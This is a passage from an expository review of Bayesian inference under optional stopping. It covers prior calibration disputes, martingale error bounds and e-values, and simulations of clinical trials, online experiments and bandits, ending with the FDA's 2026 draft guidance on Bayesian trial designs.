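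Jeffreys's own advice is better evidence that default priors are not beliefs. He recommended a Cauchy prior for testing whether a mean is zero and a flat prior for estimating the same mean, and nobody can believe both about one quantity. A researcher who follows him uses each prior as a tool for a particular task. Showing that her odds would be accurate if true effects followed the Cauchy prior does not tell her how accurate they will be in her field.

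A subjective Bayesian who would accept the bets her prior implies has more reason to trust prior calibration. Even so, de Heide and Grünwald quote de Finetti's advice that subjectivists should check what happens under other initial opinions in "a reasonable neighborhood" of their own. The table above is such a check, and it gives a worse result for studies that stop early.

### Good error rates from the same test

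Felix Schönbrodt, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues found that the default Bayesian t-test performs well under optional stopping by frequentist standards. In their 2017 simulations, researchers collected at least 20 observations, then continued until the Bayes factor rose above a threshold B, favouring an effect, or fell below 1/B, favouring none. With a threshold of 7 and a true effect of at least 0.3, the test wrongly accepted the null less than 4 per cent of the time. On average, it also needed considerably fewer observations than an ordinary t-test designed for the same error rates.

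This does not contradict the failure of calibration at an effect of 0.3. Schönbrodt and colleagues used the Bayes factor as a signal to stop and simulated how often each threshold led to a wrong decision. A threshold of 7 can give good error rates even if the stated odds of 7 to 1 are wrong. The minimum of 20 observations also helps by preventing very early stops, where the odds are least accurate.

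*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* accepts these results but warns against extending them to other tests. The t-test controls false positives because σ, the only unknown quantity under its null hypothesis, has the prior 1/σ. The default Bayes factor for comparing success rates in two groups lacks this protection, so its false positive rate can exceed the stated level under optional stopping.

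### The defenders' case

In *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, Wagenmakers and colleagues compare the Bayes factor to a thermometer because researchers can read it at any time, and the reading does not depend on when they planned to look. In their example, a researcher plans to record brain activity from electrodes implanted in 40 children with severe epilepsy, but the result is obvious after 20. A rule that forced her to test the other 20 would be hard to defend, because it would inconvenience them for nothing.

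The thermometer comparison is right about the first sense of handling optional stopping, since looking early does not change the reading. But it leaves out how well the thermometer is calibrated. In the wheat example, a reading of 10 to 1 should have been 2.6 after five observations and 11.8 after 25, so the analyst can check the result at any time but should trust it less at the start. In the epilepsy study, stopping after 20 children was safe because the result was clear enough that no reasonable change of prior would overturn it.

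Jorge Tendeiro and colleagues derived the exact probability distribution of the Bayes factor for the two tests Rouder had simulated, one against a single alternative effect and one against normally distributed effects. A Bayes factor of 10 was exactly ten times as likely under the alternative as under the null, both with a fixed sample and after a step of optional stopping. This confirms that the match Rouder found was not due to chance in his simulations. It does not answer de Heide and Grünwald's objection, because the effects in the calculation also come from the analysis prior, and Tendeiro and colleagues acknowledge that other people define the problem differently.

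Rouder argued in 2014 that it is an error to study Bayesian updating "conditional on some hypothetical truth rather than conditional on data", and he continued to defend his interpretation in later work with Julia Haaf. Etz (2016), in *sunday bayes optional stopping is no problem for bayesians*, develops the point for psychologists. Fixing the true effect is appropriate for calculating a false positive rate or the power of a test, since both are defined as probabilities given a particular truth. A posterior probability is the probability of a hypothesis given the data, so a simulation that checks it has to include studies from each hypothesis in the proportions set by the prior odds.

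De Heide and Grünwald's simulations meet that last requirement. They generate an equal number of studies from each hypothesis and then compare studies with the same stated odds. They differ from Rouder's simulations only in the effect sizes used when the null is false, which Rouder draws from the analysis prior and de Heide and Grünwald fix at a plausible value.

### What a simulation should ask

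The two sides in this exchange disagree about which true effects a simulation should use, a choice that depends on the simulation's purpose. Neither has found an error in the other's arithmetic. Sanborn and colleagues accepted Rouder's calculations, and de Heide and Grünwald reproduced them before adding their own.

Rouder's design is the right one for testing whether Bayes' theorem still works when a researcher peeks at the data, which it does. But the match he found is guaranteed by a theorem, so his simulation could have failed only through a programming mistake or bad luck. It would have succeeded equally well with an absurd prior, provided he drew the effects from that prior. Its success therefore gives psychologists no reason to think that the default prior suits their experiments, yet Rouder recommended optional stopping in practice to readers who mostly use default priors.

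A journal editor can use a simulation to estimate how many of next year's 10-to-1 findings will hold up only if the simulated effects resemble the true effects in the journal's field. De Heide and Grünwald's simulations come closer to this than Rouder's, although a single effect size represents a whole field only crudely. Their results support little more than the claim in their title, that optional stopping "can be" a problem. They found that it makes stated odds less reliable in several common tests, but they did not measure how often this has misled psychologists, which they say would take much more work.

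Sanborn and Hills suggested that psychologists could bring the analysis prior closer to the truth by using the distribution of effect sizes from past experiments. Savage's bound would then hold on average over a series of studies with effects of those sizes, though not for repeated studies of any one effect. However, Yu and colleagues found in simulations that experiments stopped at p = 0.05 overestimate the true effect, so a prior built from a literature full of such experiments would be too wide. Such a prior overstates the odds most when studies stop early.

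## Error bounds that hold when the prior is wrong or improper, 1970–2026

A prior that is too wide for the true effects can badly distort the odds when a study stops early, but it does not weaken Savage's bound on false positives, because the prior on the alternative does not affect how data are generated when the null is true. From 1970 onwards, statisticians used this fact to build tests and intervals that stay reliable under any stopping rule, in some cases with improper priors.

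### The Bayes factor as a fair bet

Let the null hypothesis be a single distribution with density f₀, and let m be the density that the alternative gives to the data after averaging over its prior. Each new observation x multiplies the Bayes factor against the null by m(x | earlier data)/f₀(x). If the null is true, the average of that multiplier is

∫ [m(x | earlier data) / f₀(x)] · f₀(x) dx = ∫ m(x | earlier data) dx = 1.

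The Bayes factor is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. The standard example of a martingale is the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Here the gambler starts with £1 and bets against the null, and the prior determines how he divides his stake among the alternatives. The calculation requires only that m integrates to one, which is true for any proper prior, even a badly chosen one.

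Jean Ville, a French mathematician, proved in his 1939 doctoral thesis that a gambler in this position is unlikely ever to become rich. If M is a nonnegative martingale that starts at M₀, then

P(M ever reaches M₀/α) ≤ α.

For a Bayes factor, which starts at one, Ville's inequality gives Savage's 1/k bound with k = 1/α. The inequality also covers processes built without a prior, and it still holds if the bets are worse than fair.

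A bad prior reduces power. Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of one and their average stays at 0.3. With a normal prior centred on zero, the Bayes factor against θ = 0 reaches 20 after 103 observations if the prior's standard deviation is 0.3, after 121 if it is 1, and after 230 if it is 100. The false positive rate is still at most 5 per cent with all three priors. A bad prior also harms calibration, because multiplying the odds by 20 is correct only if the true effects follow the prior.

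### Intervals for every stopping time

An analyst can run this test against every possible value of θ and keep the values that it has not rejected. By Bayes' theorem, the Bayes factor against a particular θ is the prior density at θ divided by the posterior density there, so she keeps each θ whose posterior density is more than a twentieth of its prior density. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show that the prior-to-posterior ratio at the true θ is a martingale for any prior that gives some weight to every value. The chance that the interval ever excludes the true θ is then at most 5 per cent. Statisticians call such a series of intervals a confidence sequence.

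The guarantee holds at each value of θ, whereas the ordinary credible interval has its coverage only on average over the prior. For example, Armitage's experimenter stopped at the fiftieth observation with an average of 0.28. With a N(0,1) prior, the usual 95 per cent credible interval runs from just above zero to 0.55. The confidence sequence from the same prior and data runs from −0.17 to 0.73, so it includes zero and is about 1.6 times as wide.

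A wrong prior makes the confidence sequence even wider. Suppose the true mean is 10, which is practically impossible under a N(0,1) prior. In a planned sample of fifty, the credible interval would contain the true mean only 71 per cent of the time, because the prior pulls the interval towards zero without widening it. If the observations average exactly 10, the confidence sequence gives 10 ± 1.47, more than three times the half-width in Armitage's example.

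Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method for a finite population in which only the order of sampling is random. In one example, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding 650 green and 350 red. After 61 draws the intervals for the two colours no longer overlap, so the sampler can stop and report a green majority. The number of green balls is fixed, and the prior on it does not describe a population of urns or anyone's opinion. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest a uniform prior for people with no idea of the answer, and add that a bolder guess does fairly little harm if it turns out wrong.

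### Nulls that leave something unknown

Many null hypotheses contain more than one distribution because they leave a parameter unspecified, such as the success rate that two groups share. A Bayesian also puts a prior on that rate, and Ville's inequality then bounds the probability of false rejection averaged over the prior. If the prior gives the true rate a weight of one tenth, a 5 per cent bound on the average guarantees only that the probability of false rejection at that rate is at most 50 per cent. A continuous prior gives each individual rate zero weight, so the bound on the average implies no limit at any particular rate.

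Measuring the evidence against whichever member of the null fits best restores the bound. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, describe a ratio of this kind that Larry Wasserman and colleagues published in 2020. Its numerator is the product of the probabilities predicted for each observation from the earlier ones under the alternative. Its denominator is the highest probability that any member of the null gives to the whole record. The true member's probability cannot exceed that maximum, so the ratio never exceeds the gambler's wealth in a game against the true member alone. The method works for almost any null, but taking the maximum weakens the evidence against a false null.

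Another solution is to choose the null's prior to suit the alternative's. Hendriksen and colleagues report that for any prior on the alternative, there is a matching prior on the null that makes the error bound hold for every distribution in the null. The guarantee covers researchers who decide after each complete batch whether to collect another, but it does not extend to stopping after any observation. The matching priors can also be quite unlike the usual defaults.

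In the t-test, the error bound holds without any adjustment when the unknown standard deviation σ has the improper prior 1/σ. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the mean is zero, with σ unspecified. Dividing each observation by the size of the first gives the ratios x₂/|x₁|, x₃/|x₁| and so on, which don't depend on the units of measurement. Under the null, these ratios have the same joint distribution whatever σ is. James Berger, Luis Pericchi and Julia Varshavsky proved in 1998 that the Bayes factor with the prior 1/σ under both hypotheses equals the likelihood ratio based on the ratios alone. The Bayes factor against the null is therefore a martingale under the null for every σ, and if the null is true, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

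The prior 1/σ has this property because it stays the same when the units of measurement change. For example, it gives the same mass to values of σ between 1 and 2 as to values between 10 and 20. It is called the right-Haar prior for changes of scale, and other families of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, have their own right-Haar priors. When the two hypotheses share an unknown mean as well as an unknown σ, the right-Haar prior is again 1/σ. Hendriksen and colleagues prove the error bound for all such families, provided both hypotheses use the right-Haar prior on the parameter they share. The prior on the effect itself can be any proper prior, such as a Cauchy.

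Most improper priors do not correspond to a family of transformations. For counts of rare events, for example, Jeffreys' prior for the unknown rate is improper, but no change of units turns counts at one rate into counts at another. In such cases, the guarantee from Hendriksen and colleagues holds only on average over the posterior that the first observation produces.

They also restrict the stopping rule in the t-test. It may depend on the Bayes factor or on the ratios, but not on the scale of the data, which excludes a rule such as stopping once the sum of squares passes 20. Calibration requires this restriction. They suspect that the false positive guarantee also fails without it, but this is too cautious for a test that rejects when the Bayes factor is at least 20. Their own theorem limits the chance that the factor ever reaches 20, and the test can reject only if it does, whatever the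 stopping rule.

### A flat prior on the quantity of interest

Armitage's analyst put her flat prior on the mean itself, which both hypotheses do not share, so the argument from ratios does not help her. Herbert Robbins, an American statistician, found a boundary for this case in 1970. He averaged the likelihood ratio against a given value of θ over a flat prior. With the density of that prior set at 1/√(2π), which keeps the formula short, the result is

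Kₙ = (1/√n) · exp(z²/2),

where z is the distance of the sample average from that θ in standard errors. K behaves like the gambler's wealth in that its expected next value, given the data so far, equals its present value. But its overall expected value is infinite at every n, even when θ is the true value. Ville's inequality then says only that a probability is at most infinity.

Robbins stated his boundary without proof. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales*, supply the proof and a general theory. If monitoring begins at observation m, their inequality is

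P(M reaches C at or after m) ≤ P(Mₘ ≥ C) + (1/C) · E[Mₘ, counting only runs with Mₘ < C].

The proof splits the runs into two groups. Some have already reached C when monitoring begins, and the first term counts them all as failures. The others start below C, so their expected value is finite and the ordinary inequality applies.

For normal observations with a standard deviation of one, monitored from the first observation, the 5 per cent limit corresponds to C of about 50. The resulting interval is

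x̄ ± √(7.81 + ln n)/√n.

The chance that this interval ever excludes θ is at most 5 per cent, whatever the value of θ. The next table compares this interval's boundary with the usual one and with the boundary from a proper prior. Each entry is the number of standard errors from zero at which the method rejects θ = 0.

| Observations | Usual 95 per cent interval | N(0,1) prior, Bayes factor of 20 | Flat prior, Robbins's boundary |
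|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 3.66 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 3.04 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 3.27 | 3.52 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 3.90 | 4.13 |

Armitage's experimenter is certain to cross the line at 1.96, but he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of crossing either of the other two lines. Both rise faster than z can grow under the law of the iterated logarithm.

If the analyst commits to not looking at the data before the tenth observation, ln n in the formula becomes ln(n/10), and the boundary at 100 observations falls from 3.52 to 3.18. So the interval depends on when monitoring starts, though not on when it ends. It also assumes that the data are normally distributed. Wang and Ramdas give a wider version, whose boundary at 100 observations is 3.99, for any sub-Gaussian data, meaning data with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

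The arbitrary scale of a flat prior makes an ordinary Bayes factor arbitrary, but it does not affect this interval. Doubling the prior density doubles both K and the value of C that gives a 5 per cent limit.

A very wide proper prior gives nearly the same posterior as the flat prior, but under the ordinary inequality it gives a wider boundary. After fifty observations, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1,000 puts the boundary at 4.87 standard errors, compared with 3.42 for the flat prior, and the boundary grows without limit as the prior widens. Wang and Ramdas attribute the difference to the inequality. If the analyst applies the extended version to the wide priors, starting from the first observation, the resulting boundaries approach Robbins's.

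None of these results answers Armitage's objection to the flat-prior credible interval. At fifty observations, the flat posterior gives Robbins's interval a probability of 99.94 per cent. The interval is that wide so that its error bound holds whenever the experimenter stops, but someone who believed the flat posterior would see no reason for the extra width.

### E-values

The methods above share a property that can be defined without reference to priors. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under every distribution in the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, its chance of reaching 20 under the null is at most 5 per cent. An e-process is a sequence whose value at every stopping time is an e-value. The Bayes factor against a simple null is an e-process, and so is the t-test's Bayes factor with the prior 1/σ, if the stopping rule does not depend on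 the scale of the data. Robbins's K is not, because its expectation is infinite, and Wang and Ramdas had to extend the definition to include it.

Some e-values involve no serious alternative hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of bits came from fair coin flips by compressing it with a zip program. If 1,000 bits shrink to 980, the e-value is 2²⁰, or about a million, which is overwhelming evidence that the bits did not come from fair flips. But nobody would conclude that they came from the strange probability distribution implicit in the zip program.

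*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) also treats the prior as a tuning choice, one that affects how fast a gambler's money grows when the null is false. If the prior gives an alternative a weight of 0.1, the gambler puts a tenth of his money on it, but he need not think it has a 10 per cent chance of being true.

Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, works out which choice is best for observations between 0 and 1 when the null fixes their mean at μ₀. A bet of size β multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + β(x − μ₀), and the prior spreads his money over different values of β. Let β* be the bet that makes his wealth grow fastest, and let ℓ be its growth rate. With the best priors, the expected number of observations before rejection is close to

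[ln(1/α) + ln ln(1/|β*|)] / ℓ

when α is small. The first term is the price of a low error rate and the second is the price of not knowing β* in advance. A uniform prior puts little money on very small bets, so its second term is roughly ln(1/|β*|). If β* is 0.001, that is 6.9 instead of 1.9. Taken at face value with α at 0.05, the formula makes the uniform prior about twice as slow, and the ratio has no upper limit as α and β* shrink together. The priors that do best have a density that rises steeply towards zero, like the one Good suggested at the 1959 forum.

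A tuning choice has to stay fixed while the data arrive, for e-values as much as for Bayes factors. Ramdas and colleagues warn particularly against priors that depend on the sample size. Suppose an analyst gives the alternative a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1/√n and recalculates it at each look. Her Bayes factor is then exp(z²/4)/√2, which is a valid e-value at any sample size fixed in advance. But it exceeds 3 whenever z exceeds 2.40, so Armitage's experimenter is certain to reach 3, whereas with a fixed prior his chance would be at most one in three. He is also certain to reach 20, though usually only after an enormous sample. If the analyst instead plans for 100 observations and uses a standard deviation of 0.1 throughout, the bound holds wherever she stops.

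### Is a bound on error a measure of evidence?

For a simple null, a Bayes factor with a fixed proper prior does not depend on the stopping rule, as Savage wanted. It also limits the probability that an experimenter who keeps sampling will find strong evidence against a true null, as Armitage wanted. Chugg and colleagues list 21 criteria that statisticians and philosophers have proposed for a measure of evidence, including independence from the reason for stopping and control of long-run error. They conclude that e-values and e-processes combine attractive features of p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors and deserve serious consideration, but they warn against treating the list as a scorecard.

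A small e-value means that a gambler betting against the null failed to make money, which need not support the null. A gambler who never bets always has £1, whether the null is true or false. A small e-value can support the null only if its reciprocal is also an e-value for the test with the null and alternative swapped, and the alternative is a hypothesis that someone could seriously hold. A likelihood ratio between two such hypotheses meets both conditions.

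A harder problem with large e-values is that their size can depend on how the analyst combines the data. Suppose two batches of fifty observations both average 0.3, and she tests whether the mean is zero, using a N(0,1) prior under the alternative. If she starts afresh with that prior for each batch and multiplies the results, she gets 1.6. If she analyses all hundred observations together, she gets 8.6. A Bayesian has a reason to prefer 8.6, since the prior should be updated on the first batch before it is used for the second. But both numbers are valid e-values with the same error bound, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either. Chugg and colleagues list agreement between such analyses as a separate criterion, and note that products of e-values fail it.

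A rejection can also remain valid under the error bound after the data have come to favour the rejected value. Suppose a study's average is 3.28 standard errors above zero after 100 observations, which gives a Bayes factor of just over 20 against zero with the N(0,1) prior. After 400 observations, the average is only two standard errors above zero and the Bayes factor is 0.37, so the full data favour zero by nearly 3 to 1. A frequentist may still reject zero, because if zero is true, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas likewise allow an analyst to keep only the values that lie in all of her intervals so far, without losing the coverage guarantee. If she does this and an early interval excludes zero, she will continue to exclude it even when later data favour it.

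## Wrong priors in simulated trials and online experiments, 2016–2026

Error bounds like Savage's limit the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, however badly the analyst chose her prior. People who run drug trials and online tests also want to know how often their stated probabilities are right and how large the real effects are. Their answers to both questions depend on the prior, and simulations over the past decade have measured how much.

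### Harrell's 50,000 trials

In 2017 Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, simulated 50,000 clinical trials with an analysis after every patient. He drew each drug's true effect, in standard deviations of the patients' outcomes, from an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero. The wider one gave a 10 per cent chance of an effect above 1, and the narrower one a 5 per cent chance of an effect above 0.25. He also used this mixture as the prior in the analysis. A trial stopped for success when the posterior probability of a benefit reached 0.95. It stopped for futility when the posterior probability that the effect was below 0.05, which he took as the smallest worthwhile benefit, reached 0.9. Any other trial ended at 500 patients.

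The posterior probabilities closely matched the actual frequencies. In the 20,393 trials that stopped for success, the average posterior probability of a benefit was 0.961, and 96.0 per cent of the drugs had one. In the 28,438 that stopped for futility, the average posterior probability that the effect was below 0.05 was 0.920, and 92.3 per cent of the effects were below that value. The raw averages overestimated the benefit in trials that stopped for success, but the posterior means did not.

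As Harrell acknowledged, Bayes' theorem guarantees this agreement when the priors match. Alex Deng, Jiannan Lu and Shouyuan Chen proved a version of this result for online tests in 2016. They showed that if a company's prior is correct and it stops each test when the posterior probability of no effect falls to 5 per cent, at most 5 per cent of its discoveries will be false, however often it checks the data.

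About 4 per cent of Harrell's successes, some 800 trials, were of drugs with no benefit. They made up only 3 per cent of the roughly 25,000 trials of such drugs. But many of those drugs were harmful enough to have almost no chance of success, so a drug with an effect of exactly zero would succeed more often than that.

The probabilities would not have agreed if Harrell had drawn the effects from a distribution other than his prior. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, narrower than either part of his mixture. The table gives the correct probability of a benefit when the analyst's posterior probability has just reached 0.95.

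| Patients at stopping | Correct probability, Harrell's analysis prior | Correct probability, flat analysis prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 69% |
| 100 | 91% | 88% |
| 500 | 94% | 93% |

Harrell's prior does somewhat better than the flat one because, early in the trial, a larger average is needed to bring the posterior probability to 0.95. If the true effects had instead been more spread out than he assumed, with a standard deviation of 1, the correct probability after ten patients would have been 99 per cent, and the analyst would have been too cautious.

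### Peeking at online tests

Companies that test two versions of a web page can watch the results as they arrive, and many commercial testing platforms report a posterior probability that the new version is better. Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, simulated what happens when a company stops a test as soon as that probability is high enough.

In Schultzberg and Frånberg's basic comparison, the new version has either no effect or an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The company checks the results after every 50 users in each group, up to 5,000 per group. A false positive means deciding that a new version with no effect is better. The averages in the last column include only tests with a real effect that stopped before reaching the limit.

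| Stopping rule | False positives | Average users per group, real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, at every look | 30.3% | 185 |
| Flat prior, probability of a benefit above 0.95 | 30.3% | 185 |
| Flat prior, expected loss below 0.02 | 49.9% | 85 |
| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.2 | 1.9% | 502 |
| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.4 | 1.6% | 525 |

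The first two rows agree exactly because they describe the same rule under a flat prior. A company that switches from p-values to flat-prior posteriors therefore keeps the same error rate.

The expected-loss rule stops once the average loss from choosing the wrong version, calculated from the company's own posterior, is small enough to ignore. It then picks whichever version is ahead, so when the new version is useless, the rule still picks it half the time. Its advocates never meant it to limit false positives, and in the simulations it had the lowest total losses when launching a useless version cost nothing. But launching usually costs something in maintenance and added complexity. Once that cost exceeded about 2 per cent of a typical real effect, the company did better by waiting for a Bayes factor of just 2.

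The false positive rates in the Bayes factor rows are below the 5 per cent bound from Ville's inequality, partly because the factor can also reach 20 when the new version looks worse, which does not count as a false positive here. When there was a real effect, stopping by the Bayes factor took longer because it required nearly three times as many users as stopping by the flat-prior posterior.

### What a prior from past tests can spoil

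To convert a Bayes factor into the probability that an effect is real, an analyst must assume what share of effects are real, and the simulations varied that assumption too. Wrong assumptions made the stated probabilities wrong, but the false positive rate stayed below its limit because the assumption changes neither the Bayes factor nor the threshold. Suppose 30 per cent of a company's ideas have a real effect and the rest have none. At a Bayes factor of 20, the correct probability of a real effect is 90 per cent. An analyst who assumes that half of all ideas have an effect will report 95 per cent, and one who assumes that 5 per cent do will report 51 per cent.

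A company with a long record of tests can estimate the share of real effects, p, and their spread, and build both into the stopping rule. Instead of waiting for the Bayes factor B to reach 20, it waits until

(1 − p) + p·B

reaches 20. If p is 0.3, B has to reach about 64. This stricter rule keeps the probability that a reported effect is null at or below 0.7/20, or 3.5 per cent, if the estimates are right.

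The estimates can be wrong in ways that more data will not correct. If a company keeps only its significant results, it will conclude that nearly every idea works, so its estimate of p will approach one and the threshold for B will fall back to 20. If it pools programmes with different success rates, it will get a p and a spread that fit none of them. Schultzberg and Frånberg compared tests using priors from such records with tests using the correct prior and with group-sequential tests, which set the number of looks in advance and require much stronger evidence at the early looks. Each test had up to 1,000 users per group. The last column gives the average squared error of the effect estimate, in thousandths, among tests that stopped and had a real effect to detect.

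| Method | False positives | Real effects detected | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential test, 14 looks | 5.1% | 99.6% | 5.9 |
| Group-sequential test, 21 looks | 5.2% | 99.7% | 6.3 |
| Bayes factor, normal prior, no past tests | 1.1% | 94.1% | 3.0 |
| Bayes factor, correct share and spread | 0.3% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| Bayes factor, prior from significant results only | 1.3% | 95.3% | 4.5 |
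| Bayes factor, prior from pooled programmes | 0.7% | 91.0% | 10.4 |

Every real effect was 0.2. A squared error of 2.7 thousandths corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05, and 10.4 thousandths to about 0.10, or half the effect. The pooled prior did worse than the group-sequential tests, which use no prior.

This happened because the pooled prior had a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.20, which made large effects seem more likely than they were. Under the pooled prior, the company can stop after 50 users per group if the new version is ahead by 0.67, and the estimated effect is then 0.51. Under the correct prior, the lead must be 0.85, and the estimate is 0.41. If the real effect is 0.2, both estimates are far too high, but the lead at that point reaches 0.67 about fifteen times as often as it reaches 0.85. The pooled prior therefore leads to more early stops and shrinks the resulting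 estimates less.

The advantage of the "correct" prior in the table depends on the effect size. That prior was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the simulated effects were all exactly 0.2, so no prior in the table matched the generating distribution. Shrinking estimates towards zero works well when the effect is 0.2. If it were 0.8, the same prior would shrink them too much, at least in tests that stop early.

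False positives also return when a company tracks many measures at once. In a further simulation, each experiment had ten measures, and the company launched a version if any of them passed the threshold. It launched about 7 per cent of useless versions with the correct prior. That rose to about 20 per cent with a prior built only from significant results, whether the company had ten past experiments or 500. The guarantee for each single measure still held. However, the company had relied on the prior to correct for the other nine measures, and a prior under which every idea is expected to work cannot provide that correction.

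### When the prior also decides who gets what

The tests described so far gave the two versions equal numbers of users. A multi-armed bandit compares several options and sends more users to those that seem best. Thompson sampling, a common method, gives each option a share of the next batch of users equal to the posterior probability that it is the best, so a wrong prior can affect the data as well as the analysis.

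Loecher's *The Perils of Misspecified Priors and Optional Stopping in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) simulated experiments with ten options and batches of 500 users. The success rates came from a beta distribution that was either wide, so that the options differed a good deal, or four times narrower. The analysis prior was uniform, equal to the generating prior, or wrong, with the right variance but a mean a third of the true one. One stopping rule ended the experiment when some option had a 95 per cent probability of being the best. The rule in the table ended it when there was a 95 per cent probability that switching to another option would raise the success rate by less than 1 per cent of its current value.

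| | Uniform prior | Matched prior | Wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options far apart: stopped early | 75% | 83% | 100% |
| Options far apart: correct when stopped | 98% | 96% | 49% |
| Options close together: stopped early | 21% | 39% | 100% |
| Options close together: correct when stopped | 94% | 96% | 27% |

Under the other rule, early stops were correct 95 per cent of the time with a matched prior and options far apart, and 49 per cent with the wrong prior. With options close together, the wrong prior was right only 21 per cent of the time. The uniform prior mostly erred the other way, by failing to stop at all. (One figure suggests otherwise, with 80 per cent correct under the first rule for close options, but only about five of the 500 experiments had stopped.)

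A prior with too low a mean does harm here because it lowers the estimates most for the options with the least data. In the narrow case, the wrong prior has the same weight as data from roughly 350 earlier users with a success rate of 2 per cent. Suppose two options both have a recorded success rate of 6 per cent, one from 1,000 users and the other from 50. The posterior means are 5.0 and 2.5 per cent, and the analyst is nearly 99 per cent sure that the first is better. Thompson sampling then sends almost no more users to the second option, so it collects too little data to correct the mistake.

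Loecher's results do not separate the effect of stopping from that of the allocation. When he let the experiments run without stopping, the wrong prior still left many of them stuck on a poor option. Stopping made the mistake final. It also made the wrong prior look best by the usual measure, the total success lost while the experiment runs, because its experiments were so short. Its average loss was 10, against 75 for the matched prior and 115 for the uniform one.

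He also tried fixed success rates with the uniform prior and two options. When the rates were 4 and 5 per cent, the experiment chose the better option about 95 per cent of the time, as claimed. When they differed by 0.05 percentage points, it chose the better option about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing the wrong option makes very little difference when the rates are that close, so these errors matter less than those from the wrong prior.

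### Sceptical priors in clinical trials

A clinical trial cannot always continue until the Bayes factor reaches 20, and its designers usually know roughly how many times they will analyse the data. A sceptical prior, which is centred on no effect and treats large effects as unlikely, can help guard against stopping too soon. It has the most influence when there are few data, so declaring success early requires stronger results than declaring it later.

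Suppose a trial will enrol 400 patients, with analyses after 100, 200, 300 and 400, and will declare success if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.975. If the prior carries as much information as 100 patients who showed no effect on average, the trial succeeds after n patients when z exceeds

1.96 × √(1 + 100/n).

The next table compares this boundary with three others. The Bayes factor in the fourth column compares no effect with an effect drawn from the same sceptical prior. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary in the last column is a standard frequentist boundary for group-sequential trials.

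| Patients | Flat prior, 0.975 | Sceptical prior, 0.975 | Bayes factor of 4 | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.96 | 2.77 | 2.63 | 4.05 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.86 |
| 300 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 400 | 1.96 | 2.19 | 2.34 | 2.02 |

If the drug has no effect, the flat prior leads to a false success about 6 per cent of the time. The sceptical prior lowers this to about 2.5 per cent, the usual limit for a drug trial, with the same 0.975 threshold.

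The protection depends on the schedule of looks. An experimenter who could go on sampling forever would be certain to cross the sceptical boundary, as with any normal prior that has no lump of probability at zero. With many more looks, the designer would need a stronger prior to keep the error rate at 2.5 per cent. A prior made more sceptical because the trial has more looks reflects the trial's design rather than an opinion about the drug, which is also the subjectivist's complaint about Jeffreys' rule. A designer who chose the prior because similar drugs have failed avoids this objection but has no assurance that the error rate will be 2.5 per cent.

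When a drug works very well, a sceptical prior can pull the reported interval far below the true effect, as the narrow prior did in Zhou and Ji's trials.

A known schedule also allows a lower Bayes factor threshold. At these four looks, a threshold of 20 would give false successes only about 0.2 per cent of the time, far less than the design permits, while a threshold of 4 keeps the rate just under 2.5 per cent. Samuel Pawel and Leonhard Held developed designs of this kind in *Bayes factor group sequential designs* (2026). Schultzberg and Frånberg note that with normal data and a normal prior, designers can calculate the chance of detecting a real effect from a formula instead of simulating it. However, designers who use the lower threshold lose the freedom to add looks later, because it limits false successes only over the planned looks, whereas the threshold of 20 limits them over any number.

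### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can be sold, set out its view of such designs in a non-binding draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026). Comments were due by 13 March (Federal Register, 2026), and no final version had appeared by early December 2026.

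The agency expects a company to define success in advance, usually as a posterior probability of at least some minimum drug effect that is above a threshold c. It describes several ways to choose c, which differ greatly in how they account for the stopping rule.

One way to choose c, the posterior probability required for success, is to limit the chance of any false success to 2.5 per cent over all the analyses and main outcomes. The FDA suggests this for complicated designs that do not borrow outside data, and for priors meant to carry no information. The company has to state a success criterion for each interim look and show, usually by simulation, that the criteria together keep to the limit. With a flat prior and one analysis, c is 0.975. With four equally spaced analyses and the same c at each, it has to be about 0.991. A posterior probability of 0.98 at the final analysis is then a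 success in the trial with one analysis and a failure in the trial with four, even if the data are identical. The FDA's approach does not change the posterior, as the stopping rule principle requires, but it makes the threshold depend on the number of planned analyses.

It also accepts sceptical priors as a substitute for changing the threshold, since they offset early results that are high by chance. It says that such priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

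A company can instead take the posterior at face value if the prior accurately sums up what people knew before the trial. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works then means a 0.02 probability that it does not, and the decision depends on whether that risk is acceptable. The FDA intends this approach mainly for trials that borrow results from earlier studies. It says that the usual false positive rate may be the wrong standard for these trials, because that rate is calculated as if the drug had no effect, while the prior rests on evidence that it has one. Another option is to choose c by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

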